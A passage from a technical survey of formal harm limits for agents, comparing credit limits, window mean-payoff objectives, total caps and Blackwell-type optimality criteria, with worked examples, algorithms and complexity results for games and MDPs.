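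A credit limit also implies the strict limit on the average, since E(n)/n is at most B/n, which tends to 0. The earlier bound on excess harm shows that, in a game with finitely many states and one kind of harm, an agent that can guarantee a mean payoff of at least 0 can also keep within a credit of (|S| − 1)W. So replacing an average limit with a credit limit in such a game doesn't make the task impossible, as long as the credit is large enough.

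### Finding the smallest sufficient credit

The bound of (|S| − 1)W is often far more than the agent needs. *Faster O(|V|^2|E|W)-Time Energy Algorithms for Optimal Strategy Synthesis in Mean Payoff Games* (2016) describes the minimum credit problem, which is to find the smallest sufficient credit in each state.

An analyst can solve it by working backwards. A step with payoff w that leads to a state needing credit f requires a credit of

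max(0, f − w)

beforehand. In its own states the agent chooses the step with the lowest requirement, and in the opponent's states the opponent chooses the highest. The analyst starts with 0 everywhere and recalculates until nothing changes.

Suppose the agent can install some equipment in one day, causing 10 units of harm, or in two days, causing 5 units each day. After that, it does no harm. The quick route has a payoff of −9 and needs a credit of 9. The slow route has two payoffs of −4 and needs a starting credit of 8. The smallest sufficient credit is therefore 8, and an operator who sets B = 8 rules out the quick route.

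In a state such as broken equipment, where every day has a payoff of −1, the requirement keeps rising by 1 and the calculation never settles. But by the bound Chatterjee and Doyen cite, no credit is enough once a requirement exceeds (|S| − 1)W, so the analyst can stop there. Each state's requirement can rise at most about |S| × W times, and each rise requires checking only the edges that leave that state. The total work is thus at most proportional to |S| × |E| × W, where |E| is the number of edges. This is manageable when W = 9, but the bound becomes over 100,000 times larger if a single step can do a million units of harm.

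An operator who sets B to the smallest credit also excludes long bad starts that the agent could have avoided. If the agent can choose between a harmless routine and the earlier chain of 1,000 worst days, the smallest credit in the initial state is 0, and setting B = 0 excludes the chain.

### Saving up

The main weakness of a credit limit is that it lets the agent use earlier harmless days to offset severe harm later. Suppose the agent does no harm for 100 days, then 10 units a day for 11 days, and 1 unit a day from then on. The harmless days raise the running total by 100, and the worst days lower it by 11 × 9 = 99. The total therefore never falls below 0, and the agent would pass even with a credit of 0.

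The longer the agent waits, the more harm it can do at once. Ten harmless years, or 3,650 days, would allow 405 worst days in a row without any credit. Operators may well give a system more freedom after ten harmless years, so the limit could become weakest when the system can do the most harm.

The operator can prevent this by capping the savings. Let the agent's balance start at B, and update it every day to

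the smaller of B and (balance + w).

The agent fails if the balance drops below 0. Velner and colleagues mention work on games with similar upper and lower bounds. With B = 27, the agent in the example still has a balance of 27 after its 100 harmless days, so it fails on the fourth of its worst days. The difference between the cap and the balance always equals the largest excess harm counted from any earlier day, or 0 if there is none. A capped balance therefore limits every excess to 27 units, as the direct window of 30 days does, but it sets no deadline for offsetting the excess.

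### Totals that have to recover only in the end

A total-payoff objective also adds up the payoffs but uses only the lower or upper limit of the running totals. If all harms are whole numbers, a threshold of −27 on the lower limit requires the excess harm to stay at or below 27 from some day on, but allows an excess of any size before then.

An agent that does the most harm possible for 1,000 days and none afterward passes at every threshold, because its running total eventually rises without bound. If it instead does 1 unit of harm a day after the first 1,000 days, its total stays at −9,000 and it fails. Early harm can therefore affect whether the agent passes, but the objective doesn't limit early harm that the agent later offsets.

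Total payoff is also much harder to check than finite credits when there are several kinds of harm. Velner and colleagues show that deciding whether finite credits suffice for all of them is coNP-complete, and that finite memory is enough whenever the agent can succeed. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide every case of total payoff with five scores.

In the proof, the agent simulates a simple computer with two counters. Two scores track each counter, one with a positive sign and one with a negative sign, and a fifth score falls by 1 at every step until the computer halts. If the agent misrepresents a counter, the opponent can move to a state where every score rises forever except the one that exposes the error. The agent therefore succeeds exactly when the computer halts, and no algorithm can determine in general whether it halts.

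An operator may also want to combine a credit limit on harm with a required average amount of useful work. *Energy mean-payoff games* (2019) shows that the problem of deciding whether the agent can guarantee both is in coNP. Finite memory is enough if the average must be strictly above its target, but the agent may need infinite memory if the average only has to be at least equal to the target. An operator can avoid this by requiring an average strictly above a slightly lower target.

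### A cap on all harm

A total cap requires H(n) ≤ K on every day n. It is a credit objective with c = 0 and a credit of K, so harmless days add no credit that the agent could use for later harm. No other objective considered here limits the total harm over an infinite run.

If the smallest possible harm on a harmful day is δ, a cap of K allows at most K/δ harmful days. After that, the agent has to work without doing any harm or shut down. The cap therefore limits how long an agent can work if it can't avoid doing harm. For example, an agent that does at least 0.1 units of harm a day can work for at most 10,000 days, or about 27 years, under a cap of 1,000 units.

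By the earlier argument about cycles, an agent in a game with finitely many states can guarantee a finite cap on total harm exactly when it can guarantee that every cycle it repeats is harmless. It can then do harm on at most |S| − 1 steps outside such cycles, so a cap of 10(|S| − 1) is enough. With five states, the agent either can keep its total harm to 40 units or cannot guarantee any cap.

Shutting down may not stop the harm either. Suppose the agent controls a pump that prevents flooding. If flood damage after a shutdown counts toward the cap, the agent may exceed the cap by stopping. If it doesn't count, the agent can meet the cap by abandoning the pump. The operator therefore has to find a safe way to shut down before relying on a cap, and reserve enough of the cap for any harm the shutdown causes.

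### Ranking policies that tie on the average

Instead of adding a limit, researchers on MDPs have refined the average itself. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, define a policy's gain as its expected long-run average payoff,

g = lim (1/T) × E[w₁ + … + w_T],

and its bias as the expected total deviation from the gain along the way,

b = lim E[(w₁ − g) + … + (w_T − g)].

If the gain depends on the state, g in the second formula is the gain of the current state. If the partial sums in that formula keep oscillating, their long-run average replaces the limit. A policy is bias-optimal if it has the highest bias among the policies with the highest gain.

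Bias rules out early harm that achieves nothing. An agent that does no harm has a payoff of 1 every day, so its gain is 1 and its bias is 0. An agent that does 10 units of harm on the first day and none afterwards also has a gain of 1, but its bias is −10. In the example by Yu and Heidt, the direct exit and the detour have the same gain, but the detour's bias is higher by K + 2.

Overtaking optimality compares running totals. A policy is overtaking optimal if, against any other policy, the lower limit of its lead in expected total payoff is at least 0. There may be no such policy, because the lead can change hands forever. For example, these two policies have the same gain and the same bias:

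| Daily harm | Running total of payoffs | Gain | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 0, 2, … | 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0.5, 1, 1, 1, … | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, … | 0 | 1/2 |

The first policy is alternately half a unit ahead and half a unit behind, so neither overtakes the other.

Blackwell optimality breaks this tie in favour of the first policy. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it maximizes the discounted total for every discount factor α sufficiently close to 1. If the first day has weight 1, the discounted totals of the two policies are 1/(1 + α) and 1/2, and the first is higher for every α below 1.

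These criteria form a series of tie-breaks. *Thresholds for Sensitive Optimality and Blackwell Optimality in Stochastic Games* places them on a scale called d-sensitive optimality, where d = −1 stands for the gain alone and d = ∞ for Blackwell optimality. Bias optimality is d = 0. For α close to 1, the discounted total of a memoryless policy is

g/(1 − α) + b + terms that vanish as α approaches 1.

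The first term grows without bound, so any difference in gain eventually outweighs any difference in bias.

### A million units for a thousandth a day

Because of this ordering, the refinements don't protect the start. Suppose a system can do far more than 10 units of harm in one step. Under its current policy it does 1 unit a day, which gives a payoff of 0. It could switch to a policy that does 1,000,001 units on the first day and 0.999 units a day from then on. The switch adds 1,000,000 units of harm on the first day and improves the daily payoff by 0.001 after that.

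Switching is better under the gain, bias, overtaking and Blackwell criteria. The new policy has the higher gain, so the two policies' biases are never compared, and its running total overtakes the old one after a billion steps. That takes about 2.7 million years at one step a day, or 32 years at one step a second. With a discount factor α, switching is worse unless 1 − α is below about one billionth, but Blackwell optimality depends only on discount factors close enough to 1.

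Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, show the same priority in a setting where it is useful. They train language models to give correct answers with less written reasoning. If p is the probability of a correct answer and L is the average number of steps to one, the discounted reward is approximately

p × (1 − (1 − α)(L − 1)).

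When α is close enough to 1, discounting ranks policies by accuracy and uses length only to break ties. One of the paper's examples compares a policy that always succeeds, in 3.5 steps on average, with one that takes two steps but succeeds 90% of the time. The reliable policy is better for every α above about 0.93. In experiments on mathematics problems, discounting shortened the models' answers substantially without reducing accuracy.

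If the average takes strict priority over early harm, a negligible improvement in the average can justify any finite amount of that harm. The same kind of priority is reasonable between accuracy and brevity, where even a small gain in accuracy can outweigh a long answer.

The refinements also rank policies, whereas a limit only separates those that pass from those that fail. Two policies with gains of 0.2 and 0.3 both meet the limit, whatever their biases. To make bias matter, an operator has to set a separate limit on it. Even this would not prevent a large temporary excess on a particular run, because bias is an expected value and describes where the total ends up.

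Some operators worry more about bad outcomes than the expected value does. They can use a risk-sensitive average, which Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, define with the formula

(1/(γn)) × ln E[exp(γ × total payoff after n steps)].

With a negative γ, this formula gives more weight to runs with a low total payoff. But it still divides by n, so the contribution of any finite opening with bounded payoffs disappears in the limit. Discounting fixes this less neatly than in the ordinary case, because the best discounted policy may depend on the date. Pitera and Stettner therefore recover only a modified form of Blackwell optimality.

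### Computing the refined policies

Much of the recent work concerns how close to 1 the discount factor α has to be. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, study the threshold above which every discount-optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal. An analyst who knows this threshold can find a Blackwell-optimal policy by solving one discounted problem. But the running time of standard methods grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − α), or faster, as α approaches 1. According to earlier results they cite, 1/(1 − α) may have to be of order 2ⁿᐟ³ for a stochastic system with n states, which is about a billion for 90 states.

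Optimizing the gain alone can be much easier. In a game without chance, 1/(1 − α) never has to exceed 8Wn³, which is 72 million for n = 100 states and W = 9. Allamigeon and colleagues give the first bounds for bias and the later tie-breaks in systems with chance where decisions may be irreversible. They also show that the number of tie-breaks needed to reach Blackwell optimality grows no faster than about √(n(1 + log W)).

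In October 2026, polynomial-time computation of Blackwell-optimal policies was still described as an open question. The same month, *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) gave an algorithm for games without chance that runs in smoothed polynomial time, meaning polynomial time on average after small random changes to the payoffs.

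For games with a fixed number of chance states, the November algorithm by Lu and colleagues calculates a discount factor so close to 1 that raising it further would not change which policies are optimal, then solves the game for that factor. The solver's number of operations doesn't depend on how close the factor is to 1, so the method avoids the usual slowdown. Its policies are Blackwell optimal as well as optimal for the mean payoff.

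Ties cause a further problem when the agent has to learn the payoffs. In an example by Boone and Tuynman, one policy earns a favourable immediate reward and a long-run average of 2 per step, while the other has a long-run average of 2 + θ. The first is better if θ is 0, but the second is better if θ is even slightly positive. No finite amount of noisy data can establish that θ is exactly 0.

Their algorithm therefore treats small differences as ties. Its tolerance after t steps is t^(−1/4), which is 0.1 after 10,000 steps and 0.001 after a trillion. The probability that it recommends the wrong policy tends to 0, but the algorithm can confirm its recommendation in finite time only if a single policy satisfies the optimality equations for gain and bias.

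If an operator kept the tolerance fixed at, say, 0.01, bias would decide between policies whose gains differ by 0.001, and the agent would reject the switch that loses a million units. But the agent would still accept a loss of any size for a gain 0.02 a day higher.

### Recording early harm in the state

A mean-payoff objective can discourage early harm if that harm permanently lowers later payoffs. Broken equipment has this effect when the operator keeps counting the damage in later payoffs. The operator can create the same effect artificially by adding a counter to the state that tracks past harm.

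Suppose the counter is the capped balance described above, starting at 27. While the balance is at least 0, the daily payoff is still 1 − h. Once the agent overdraws it, the payoff is 1 − h − D on every later day, with D = 100, say. Even a harmless day then has a payoff of −99, so any run that overdraws the balance has a mean payoff of −99 or less. An agent that surely meets the average limit can therefore never overdraw the balance, even in its first days.

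The mean payoff is still prefix-independent in the enlarged model. But adding four worst days at the start now changes the later payoffs, because the counter carries the early harm forward.

If all harms are whole numbers, the counter needs 29 values, 28 for the balance (0 to 27) and one for "overdrawn", so the model becomes 29 times as large. A counter for the ordinary credit limit would need infinitely many values, because the agent's savings could grow forever. An operator who uses a finite counter has to cap the savings, which prevents the agent from saving up.

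The penalty has to leave the agent a reason to avoid further harm. If the payoff after an overdraft were fixed at −99, 10 units of harm would rank the same as none. Subtracting D from the usual payoff avoids this, at least for harm that affects the average.

The size of D matters if the operator limits only the expected mean payoff. An agent that earns +1 a day on all other runs can overdraw the balance with probability up to 1/D and still have an expected mean payoff of 0. This probability is 50% for D = 2 and 1% for D = 100. The operator must also log actual harm separately, because the average payoff now includes an artificial penalty.

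Temporal logic is a formal language for goals such as "always stay in a safe state". *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward depends only on the current step, a car that makes one visit and then waits forever has the same average reward as one that waits from the start, so no such reward can make the visit necessary for the best average.

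Le and colleagues solve the problem with a reward machine, which makes the reward depend on a finite memory. In the example, the machine tracks whether the car has made zero, one or more visits, and it gives a reward of 1 per step only while the count is one. They prove that every goal in a large class, which includes the goals expressible in linear temporal logic, has a machine for which any policy that maximizes the average reward also maximizes the probability of achieving the goal. The machine can be designed without knowing the transition probabilities.

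When the state includes the counter, "never overdraw the balance" is a goal of this kind. A machine can give a reward of 1 a day until the first overdraft and 0 from then on. The average reward is 1 on runs with no overdraft and 0 on the others, so the expected average equals the probability that the agent never overdraws.

*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) continues this work with more flexible machines, whose memory can also change at random. Another advance concerns irreversible decisions, which Le and colleagues' translation generally produces. For example, after an overdraft the agent can never return to a positive balance. Le and colleagues' learning method solves a sequence of discounted problems, whereas Yu and Heidt's basic algorithm learns the best average directly, provided it knows which transitions are possible.

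### Four histories compared

The table below applies five of the objectives to four histories with c = 1. The growing blocks are the doubling blocks from earlier, with 3 units of harm a day in every other block. The dates show when an auditor can first prove a violation from the definition and the log.

| History | Strict average | Fixed window, 30 days | Direct window, 30 days | Credit of 27 | Total cap of 1,000 |
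|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long bad start: 1,000 worst days, then no harm | pass | pass | fail (day 30) | fail (day 4) | fail (day 101) |
| Thinning harm: 10 units on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on | pass | pass | fail (day 30) | fail (day 8) | fail (day 2¹⁰⁰) |
| Growing blocks | fail | fail | fail (day 45) | fail (day 29) | fail (day 504) |
| Saving up: 100 days at 0, 11 at 10, then 1 a day | pass | pass | fail (day 130) | pass | fail (day 1,002) |

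The credit limit and the direct window differ only in whether earlier harmless days can offset later harm. The excess harm in that history is −100 after the harmless days, then rises to −1 after the worst days and stays there, so it never comes near 27. But the window that opens on day 101 doesn't count the earlier harmless days. Its total falls to −99 by day 111 and stays there, because every later day has a payoff of 0. That window never closes, so the agent would fail the direct window objective with any window length.

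For the thinning harm, the excess on day n is 10 times the number of bad days so far, minus n:

| Day | Bad days so far | Excess harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 18 |
| 4 | 3 | 26 |
| 8 | 4 | 32 |
| 16 | 5 | 34 |
| 32 | 6 | 28 |
| 60 | 6 | 0 |

The excess peaks at 34 on day 16, and the window from day 1 closes on day 60. A credit of 34 or a direct window of 60 days would therefore accept this history.

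The total cap rejects all four histories, although the thinning harm would take more than 10²⁷ years to exceed it. Raising the cap to 10,000 would let the long bad start pass, since its total is exactly 10,000 units, but the other three would still eventually exceed the cap.

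## Checking that some policy can meet the limit

Before adopting a limit, an operator should check that some policy can meet it. For a credit limit, the operator can do this by calculating the minimum credit. Window objectives need other methods, which depend on whether the operator treats the environment as adversarial or random.

### The algorithm for a hostile environment

Chatterjee and colleagues designed an algorithm for windows of a given length ℓ. The printed version contains two errors, which *Stochastic Window Mean-Payoff Games* (Doyen, Gaba and Guha, 2023) explains and corrects.

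The corrected algorithm starts with a single window. Let Cᵢ(s) be the highest total payoff that an agent in state s can guarantee to reach at some point in the next i steps. A step with payoff w that leads to state t is worth

max(w, w + Cᵢ₋₁(t)),

where C₀ is 0 everywhere. The first term applies if the total is highest right after this step, and the second if it is highest later. In its own states the agent picks the step with the highest value, and in the opponent's states the opponent picks the lowest. The agent can close a window that opens in s within ℓ steps exactly when C_ℓ(s) is at least 0.

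For the direct version, the algorithm discards every state where C_ℓ(s) is negative and every state from which the opponent can force the run into a discarded one. The totals for the remaining states may have depended on steps that this removes, so the algorithm recalculates them and repeats the process until it has no more states to discard. From any remaining state, the agent can close the current window without entering a discarded state, and then do the same with the next window. By the inductive property of windows, every window that opened in between also closes on time.

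For the prefix-independent version, the algorithm starts with the states that pass the direct test and adds every state from which the agent can force the run to reach them. It accepts all of these states and repeats the procedure on the rest of the model. The opponent may later be able to move the run from one accepted group to another, but only to a group that the algorithm accepted earlier. This can happen only finitely many times, so only finitely many windows close late, which the fixed window objective allows.

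One of the errors was that the printed version used the best total after exactly i steps for Cᵢ, instead of the best total within i steps. Suppose the agent starts with a payoff of −1 and the opponent then chooses between continuations with running totals of −1, −2, 0 and −1, 0, −1. The window closes within three steps either way. But for each exact number of steps, the opponent can make the total negative, so the printed version rejects the starting state. This error can only make an operator give up on a limit that an agent could have met.

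The other, more dangerous error is that the printed version didn't discard the states from which the opponent can force play into a discarded state. In the counterexample by Doyen and colleagues, this version certifies a state from which the opponent can reach a losing state in one move. Operators who rely on existing software should check which version it implements.

### A fast or a slow set-up

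Suppose an agent has to set up some equipment on its first day and can do it in two ways. The fast set-up does 10 units of harm, and the agent does none afterwards. The slow set-up does 2 units, but the agent then does half a unit every day. With c = 1, the payoffs are −9 and then +1 a day for the fast set-up, and −1 and then +0.5 a day for the slow one. The highest totals within i days are:

| Days i | Fast set-up | Slow set-up | Cᵢ at the start |
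|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −8 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −7 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −5 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 18 | 8 | 7.5 | 8 |

The long-run average accepts both set-ups, and an agent that maximizes it chooses the fast one, which earns 1 a day instead of 0.5. The fixed window objective with ℓ = 5 also accepts both, since every window from the second day on closes at once. Under the direct version with ℓ = 5, the agent has to choose the slow set-up, because the first window closes on the third day with the slow set-up but not until the tenth with the fast one.

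With this protection, harm continues at 0.5 units a day forever. The fast set-up does 10 units of harm in total. The slow one reaches that total on day 17 and passes it after that, with 501.5 units done by day 1,000. The direct window therefore prevents a large excess on the first day but leads to far more harm overall. That trade-off may be right if 10 units in one day means a serious injury and half a unit means a minor nuisance. If harm simply adds up, it is a bad one, and the operator should allow a window of at least ten days.

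The table also shows which windows are too short. With ℓ = 2, C₂ is negative at the start, so no policy can meet the direct objective. From ℓ = 18 on, the policy that Doyen and colleagues construct switches to the fast set-up, although the slow one would also pass, because it always takes the step with the highest total. An operator who prefers the smaller excess has to require it separately, for example with a credit limit of 1.

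### Time and memory

One pass over a single window takes time proportional to |E| × ℓ × V, where |E| is the number of edges and V is the number of binary digits needed to write W. The direct version may need |S| such passes, and the prefix-independent version |S|². For a model with 1,000 states and 5,000 edges, with ℓ = 30 and W = 9, the bounds are 600,000 operations for one pass, 600 million for the direct version and 600 billion for the prefix-independent version. Ignoring the start therefore doesn't save an operator any work when the environment is hostile.

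The agent doesn't need much memory either. Chatterjee and colleagues gave a bound of about |S| × ℓ memory contents, or 30,000 in this model. Doyen and colleagues reduced it to ℓ, or 30, however large the model is. Their policy stores only the number of days left before the current window must close.

This is surprising, because an agent that doesn't record the window's total can't always tell whether the window has already closed. Instead, it checks Cᵢ(s), where s is its current state and i is the number of days left. If Cᵢ(s) is at least 0, the agent keeps counting down, because it can still meet the same deadline for a window that opens now. If Cᵢ(s) is negative, the agent resets the count to ℓ. The old window must already have closed, because the policy never enters a state with an open window that it can't close in time.

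The agent may need almost all of this memory. Suppose that ℓ = 30 and the opponent repeatedly imposes a loss of between 1 and 29 units. After each loss, the agent reaches a junction with exactly as many days left to recover as units it lost. Of the 29 roads from there, road i returns i units, all on its i-th day. A lower-numbered road returns too little and a higher-numbered one returns it too late, so the agent has to remember the exact loss. Choosing at random doesn't help, because a wrong choice leaves a window open too long.

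### Finding a window length that works

An operator may not know in advance which windows are long enough, but if any length is sufficient, the earlier formula (|S| − 1)(|S|W + 1) gives one that is. The original argument for the formula assumed that every cycle the opponent could force had a positive total. Chatterjee and colleagues extend the argument to cycles with a total of 0. If the window's total were still negative when the running total of such a cycle was greatest, the opponent could repeat the cycle forever and the window would never close. So if the agent can guarantee that the window eventually closes, the window's total must have reached 0 by that point in the cycle.

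The formula requires whole-number payoffs, so in the set-up example we can double all the payoffs. With three states and W = 18, a window of 2 × (3 × 18 + 1) = 110 days is sufficient, though the agent needs only three days. Since a longer window is never harder to meet, an operator can find the shortest workable length by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about seven runs of the algorithm here.

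This search is impractical if the sufficient length is in the trillions, because its running time grows in proportion to ℓ. For the bounded version, Chatterjee and colleagues give another method that doesn't depend on any window length. It uses a procedure for total-payoff games to look for states from which the opponent can keep a window open forever. The problem is in NP ∩ coNP, and a memoryless policy is enough whenever the agent can succeed.

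They also show that a polynomial algorithm for the bounded version would give one for mean-payoff games. This was strong evidence that the bounded version was hard when nobody knew a polynomial algorithm for mean-payoff games. The November algorithm by Lu and colleagues has removed that evidence, but it doesn't directly solve the window problem, because the translation only turns mean-payoff games into window problems.

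### Several kinds of harm

The problem becomes much harder if each kind of harm has its own windows. With only one kind, the agent just has to close the current window, but with several it may have to decide which window to close first, and a step that helps with one can make another worse.

To handle several kinds of harm, Chatterjee and colleagues enlarge the model so that each state also records, for each kind, the current window's total and the number of days left to close it. With ℓ = 30 and W = 9, each state of the original model needs 271 × 30 = 8,130 copies for one kind of harm, about 66 million for two and about 537 billion for three.

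Checking whether some policy can meet the limit is EXPTIME-complete, even for two kinds of harm if payoffs can be arbitrarily large. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore solve every case, even if P = NP. By contrast, the check for the strict average limit on several harms would take only polynomial time if P = NP.

The problem is even harder if the operator doesn't fix ℓ. Any algorithm for this bounded version must have a running time that grows faster than every tower of exponentials of fixed height, and in 2020 Brihaye and colleagues described whether such an algorithm exists as an open question. An operator who wants to limit several kinds of harm therefore has a strong reason to choose the window lengths in advance.

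### When chance replaces the opponent

Assuming a hostile opponent is often too pessimistic, and an operator who knows the probabilities may want to use them. Brihaye and colleagues begin their study of windows in MDPs with a small system that resembles the earlier game in which an opponent holds the agent between a day of 2 units of harm and a harmless day. In their system, a fair coin replaces the opponent, and a flip after each day of waiting determines whether the agent has to wait another day.

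As in that game, the average limit holds on every run. The first window of a round closes within ℓ days only if the wait lasts at most ℓ − 2 days, and it closes late with probability 1/2^(ℓ−2). This probability is positive and there are infinitely many rounds, so late windows almost surely occur infinitely often. The agent therefore meets the fixed window objective with probability 0 for every ℓ, and meets the bounded one with probability 0.

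The practical risk behind this verdict is small. With ℓ = 30, about one round in 268 million has a late window. A round lasts four days on average, so a late window occurs about once in 2.9 million years. The probability of even one late window in a 10,000-day run is about 1 in 107,000. An operator whose system will run for a limited time should calculate that probability instead of relying on the verdict for infinite runs. Raising the limit slightly also solves the problem, as it did in the game with the opponent.

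The all-or-nothing result is typical of end components, where an agent can stay forever. Brihaye and colleagues prove that the best probability of meeting a fixed window objective inside an end component is either 0 or 1. It is 1 exactly when the component has a part where the agent can guarantee the direct version of the objective, whatever the random outcomes.

Their algorithm therefore finds the largest end components, tests each with the algorithm for hostile environments, and calculates the highest probability of reaching one that passes. In the example with breakable equipment, the component with intact equipment passes because the agent can be careful forever, and the one with broken equipment fails. A policy that is hasty on the first day and careful afterwards meets the fixed window objective with probability 0.9.

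### Why probability 1 means every run

An agent that meets the direct fixed window objective with probability 1 meets it on every possible run. As with credit limits, a violation is complete after finitely many steps, in this case as soon as one window has stayed open for ℓ days, so any possible violation has a positive probability.

An operator who doesn't trust the estimated probabilities can still find out whether a policy can meet the direct objective with probability 1. The operator only needs to know which transitions are possible and run the algorithm for hostile environments. The result remains correct if a transition estimated at 1% actually has a probability of 20%, but it may be wrong if the operator left out a possible transition.

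The prefix-independent version differs because an agent can meet it almost surely without meeting it surely. Suppose that the agent does 2 units of harm a day during its set-up and none afterwards, and that the set-up ends after each day with probability 1/2. The set-up almost surely ends, so the agent almost surely meets the fixed window objective, even with ℓ = 1. The agent doesn't meet the objective surely, because on one possible run the set-up never ends.

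A set-up of k days needs k harmless days to offset it, so the direct objective with ℓ = 30 allows a set-up of up to 15 days. The set-up takes longer with probability 1/2¹⁵, or 1 in 32,768. The agent therefore fails the direct objective if the operator requires it to be met with probability 1, but passes if the operator requires only 0.9999.

### The price of counting the start

The threshold probability problem is to decide whether some policy succeeds with at least a given probability. Brihaye and colleagues show that for fixed windows it is P-complete, meaning that it can be solved in polynomial time and is as hard as any other problem that can. For direct fixed windows it is PSPACE-hard, so it is generally thought to have no polynomial-time algorithm.

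The proof uses a problem about staying within a budget. Suppose a courier must, with probability at least p, reach a depot while doing at most L units of harm. Each step's payoff is minus the harm it does, with L added on arrival, and every later payoff is 0. If ℓ is at least the length of the longest route, the first window closes in time exactly when the courier stays within its budget. The problem for the direct objective therefore has the same answer as the budget problem, which was already known to be PSPACE-hard. Every run that reaches the depot satisfies the prefix-independent version, however much harm the courier did on the way.

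The budget problem is hard because the best next step can depend on exactly how much of the budget is left. A courier with plenty left might choose a route that usually uses little of it but occasionally uses more, and might need a different route when the budget is low. A policy may therefore have to remember the exact total used so far.

| Requirement | Fixed window | Direct fixed window |
|---|---|---|
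| Met on every run | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Met with probability 1 | polynomial time | polynomial time, same answer as for every run |
| Met with probability at least p | polynomial time | PSPACE-hard |

The last entry is less discouraging when harm is measured on a coarse scale. Brihaye and colleagues solve the direct version on an enlarged model that records the current window's age and total, where the agent only has to avoid a set of bad states. With ℓ = 30 and W = 9, each original state becomes at most 31 × 271 = 8,401 states, which a computer can handle if the original model is small. If a single step can do a million units of harm, the number rises to about 930 million. An operator can often avoid this by measuring harm in larger units and rounding each day's harm up, so that the check never underestimates the harm.

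### Gambling to close a window

Brihaye and colleagues leave the direct bounded version out of their main analysis because it is "not well-behaved" when chance is involved. In their example, the agent starts with a payoff of −1. It can then repeat a gamble that adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability, as many times as it chooses, or move permanently to a safe state. If it moves while the total is negative, the first window never closes.

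The agent can meet the objective with probability 1 by gambling until the total is back to 0 and then moving to the safe state. But it can't set a maximum number of gambles in advance, because it might lose all of them. It also has to remember a total that can fall without limit, so no policy with finite memory can meet the objective with probability 1.

If the agent loses each gamble with probability 60%, the same policy succeeds with a probability of only 2/3. Here, whether the agent can succeed with probability 1 depends on the exact transition probabilities, while in most MDP problems it depends only on which transitions are possible.

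For an operator who wants to prevent harm, the successful policy is a bigger problem than the mathematical complications. With c = 1, each gamble is a day on which the agent does either 0 or 2 units of harm. The agent keeps gambling to make up for one unit of excess. After 10,000 fair gambles, it has about a 0.8% chance of still being behind, and in those cases its excess averages about 125 units. It could have stopped at 1 unit by moving to the safe state on the second day, but that would fail the direct bounded objective. A direct window of fixed length limits such gambling because it also limits the excess.

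### Opponents and chance together

Some environments contain both chance and opponents, such as random equipment failures and saboteurs. Doyen and colleagues extend the window results to these environments, which are called stochastic games. For fixed windows, a computer can decide in polynomial time whether an agent can succeed with probability 1, or with some positive probability. Deciding whether it can succeed with a given probability p is in NP ∩ coNP. For bounded windows, all three problems are in NP ∩ coNP. The agent needs no more memory than in games without chance. The 2024 paper by Doyen and colleagues, discussed earlier, studies the expected window payoff in the same kind of game.

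The extension works because the opponent can repeatedly try to produce a late window. Suppose there is no state from which the agent could surely meet the fixed window objective if the opponent also chose the random outcomes. Then an opponent with that power could always force another late window within a bounded number of steps. When the outcomes are actually random, they match the opponent's choices with at least some fixed positive probability on each attempt, so the opponent almost surely produces late windows infinitely often. Therefore, if the agent has any chance of success, there must be some state from which it can surely succeed.

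This doesn't hold for every prefix-independent objective. A fair coin almost surely comes up heads infinitely often, but an adversary choosing the outcomes could prevent heads from ever appearing. The method doesn't cover the direct versions because they aren't prefix-independent. An operator can still treat chance as an adversary to test whether a direct fixed window objective can be met with probability 1, since a violation takes only finitely many steps.

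### A guaranteed limit and a better probable one

An operator may want a modest limit that holds on every run and a stricter one that holds with probability 1. Gaba shows that, for window objectives, an agent may be able to meet each limit separately but not both together.

In one example, ℓ = 2 and the average payoff has to be at least 1 on every run and at least 5 with probability 1. If the payoff is 6 minus the day's harm, these requirements limit average harm to 5 units and 1 unit a day. The agent starts in a state where it can stay forever and meet the weaker limit. It can also try to reach a state where it would meet the stricter limit forever. Each attempt either succeeds or sends the agent back, at random, and each failed attempt produces a two-day window that violates even the weaker limit.

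To meet the stricter limit with probability 1, the agent has to keep trying until it succeeds. But every attempt could fail, and on such a run late windows keep occurring forever. Although this has probability 0, the weaker limit has to hold on every run, so the agent can't satisfy both requirements.

An agent that gives up after a fixed number of attempts can meet the stricter limit with a probability as close to 1 as the operator likes. If each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, an agent that gives up after ten attempts reaches the better state with probability 1,023/1,024, and one that gives up after 20 fails with a probability of about one in a million. The weaker limit still holds on every run, because only finitely many windows close late. Gaba calls this sure-limit-sure satisfaction, which means that for every ε above 0, some policy surely meets the weaker limit and meets the stricter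 one with probability at least 1 − ε.

To check for such a policy, an operator can first keep only the states from which the agent can surely meet the weaker limit, then test whether the agent can meet the stricter limit with probability 1 without leaving those states. The order matters because a policy that meets the stricter limit might pass through states where the weaker one is no longer guaranteed.

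Checking whether a policy can meet the weaker limit on every run and the stricter limit with probability 1 takes a more careful search. The agent must be able to keep trying to meet the stricter limit forever without producing a late window under the weaker one, so Gaba uses the direct version as a subroutine. Both problems can be solved in polynomial time for fixed windows and are in NP ∩ coNP for bounded ones.

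The agent may need very many attempts if success depends on several lucky events in a row. If each attempt requires ten successful coin tosses, the agent needs about 4,700 attempts to bring the probability that they all fail down to 1%. Each failed attempt may cause a late window, and the weaker limit allows all of these because it is prefix-independent. A guarantee that holds on every run can therefore permit thousands of violations before an attempt succeeds.

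Gaba considers only the prefix-independent versions. With direct fixed windows, an agent that meets the stricter limit with probability 1 meets it on every run, so adding the weaker limit changes nothing. The direct bounded version has the problems with random walks described above.

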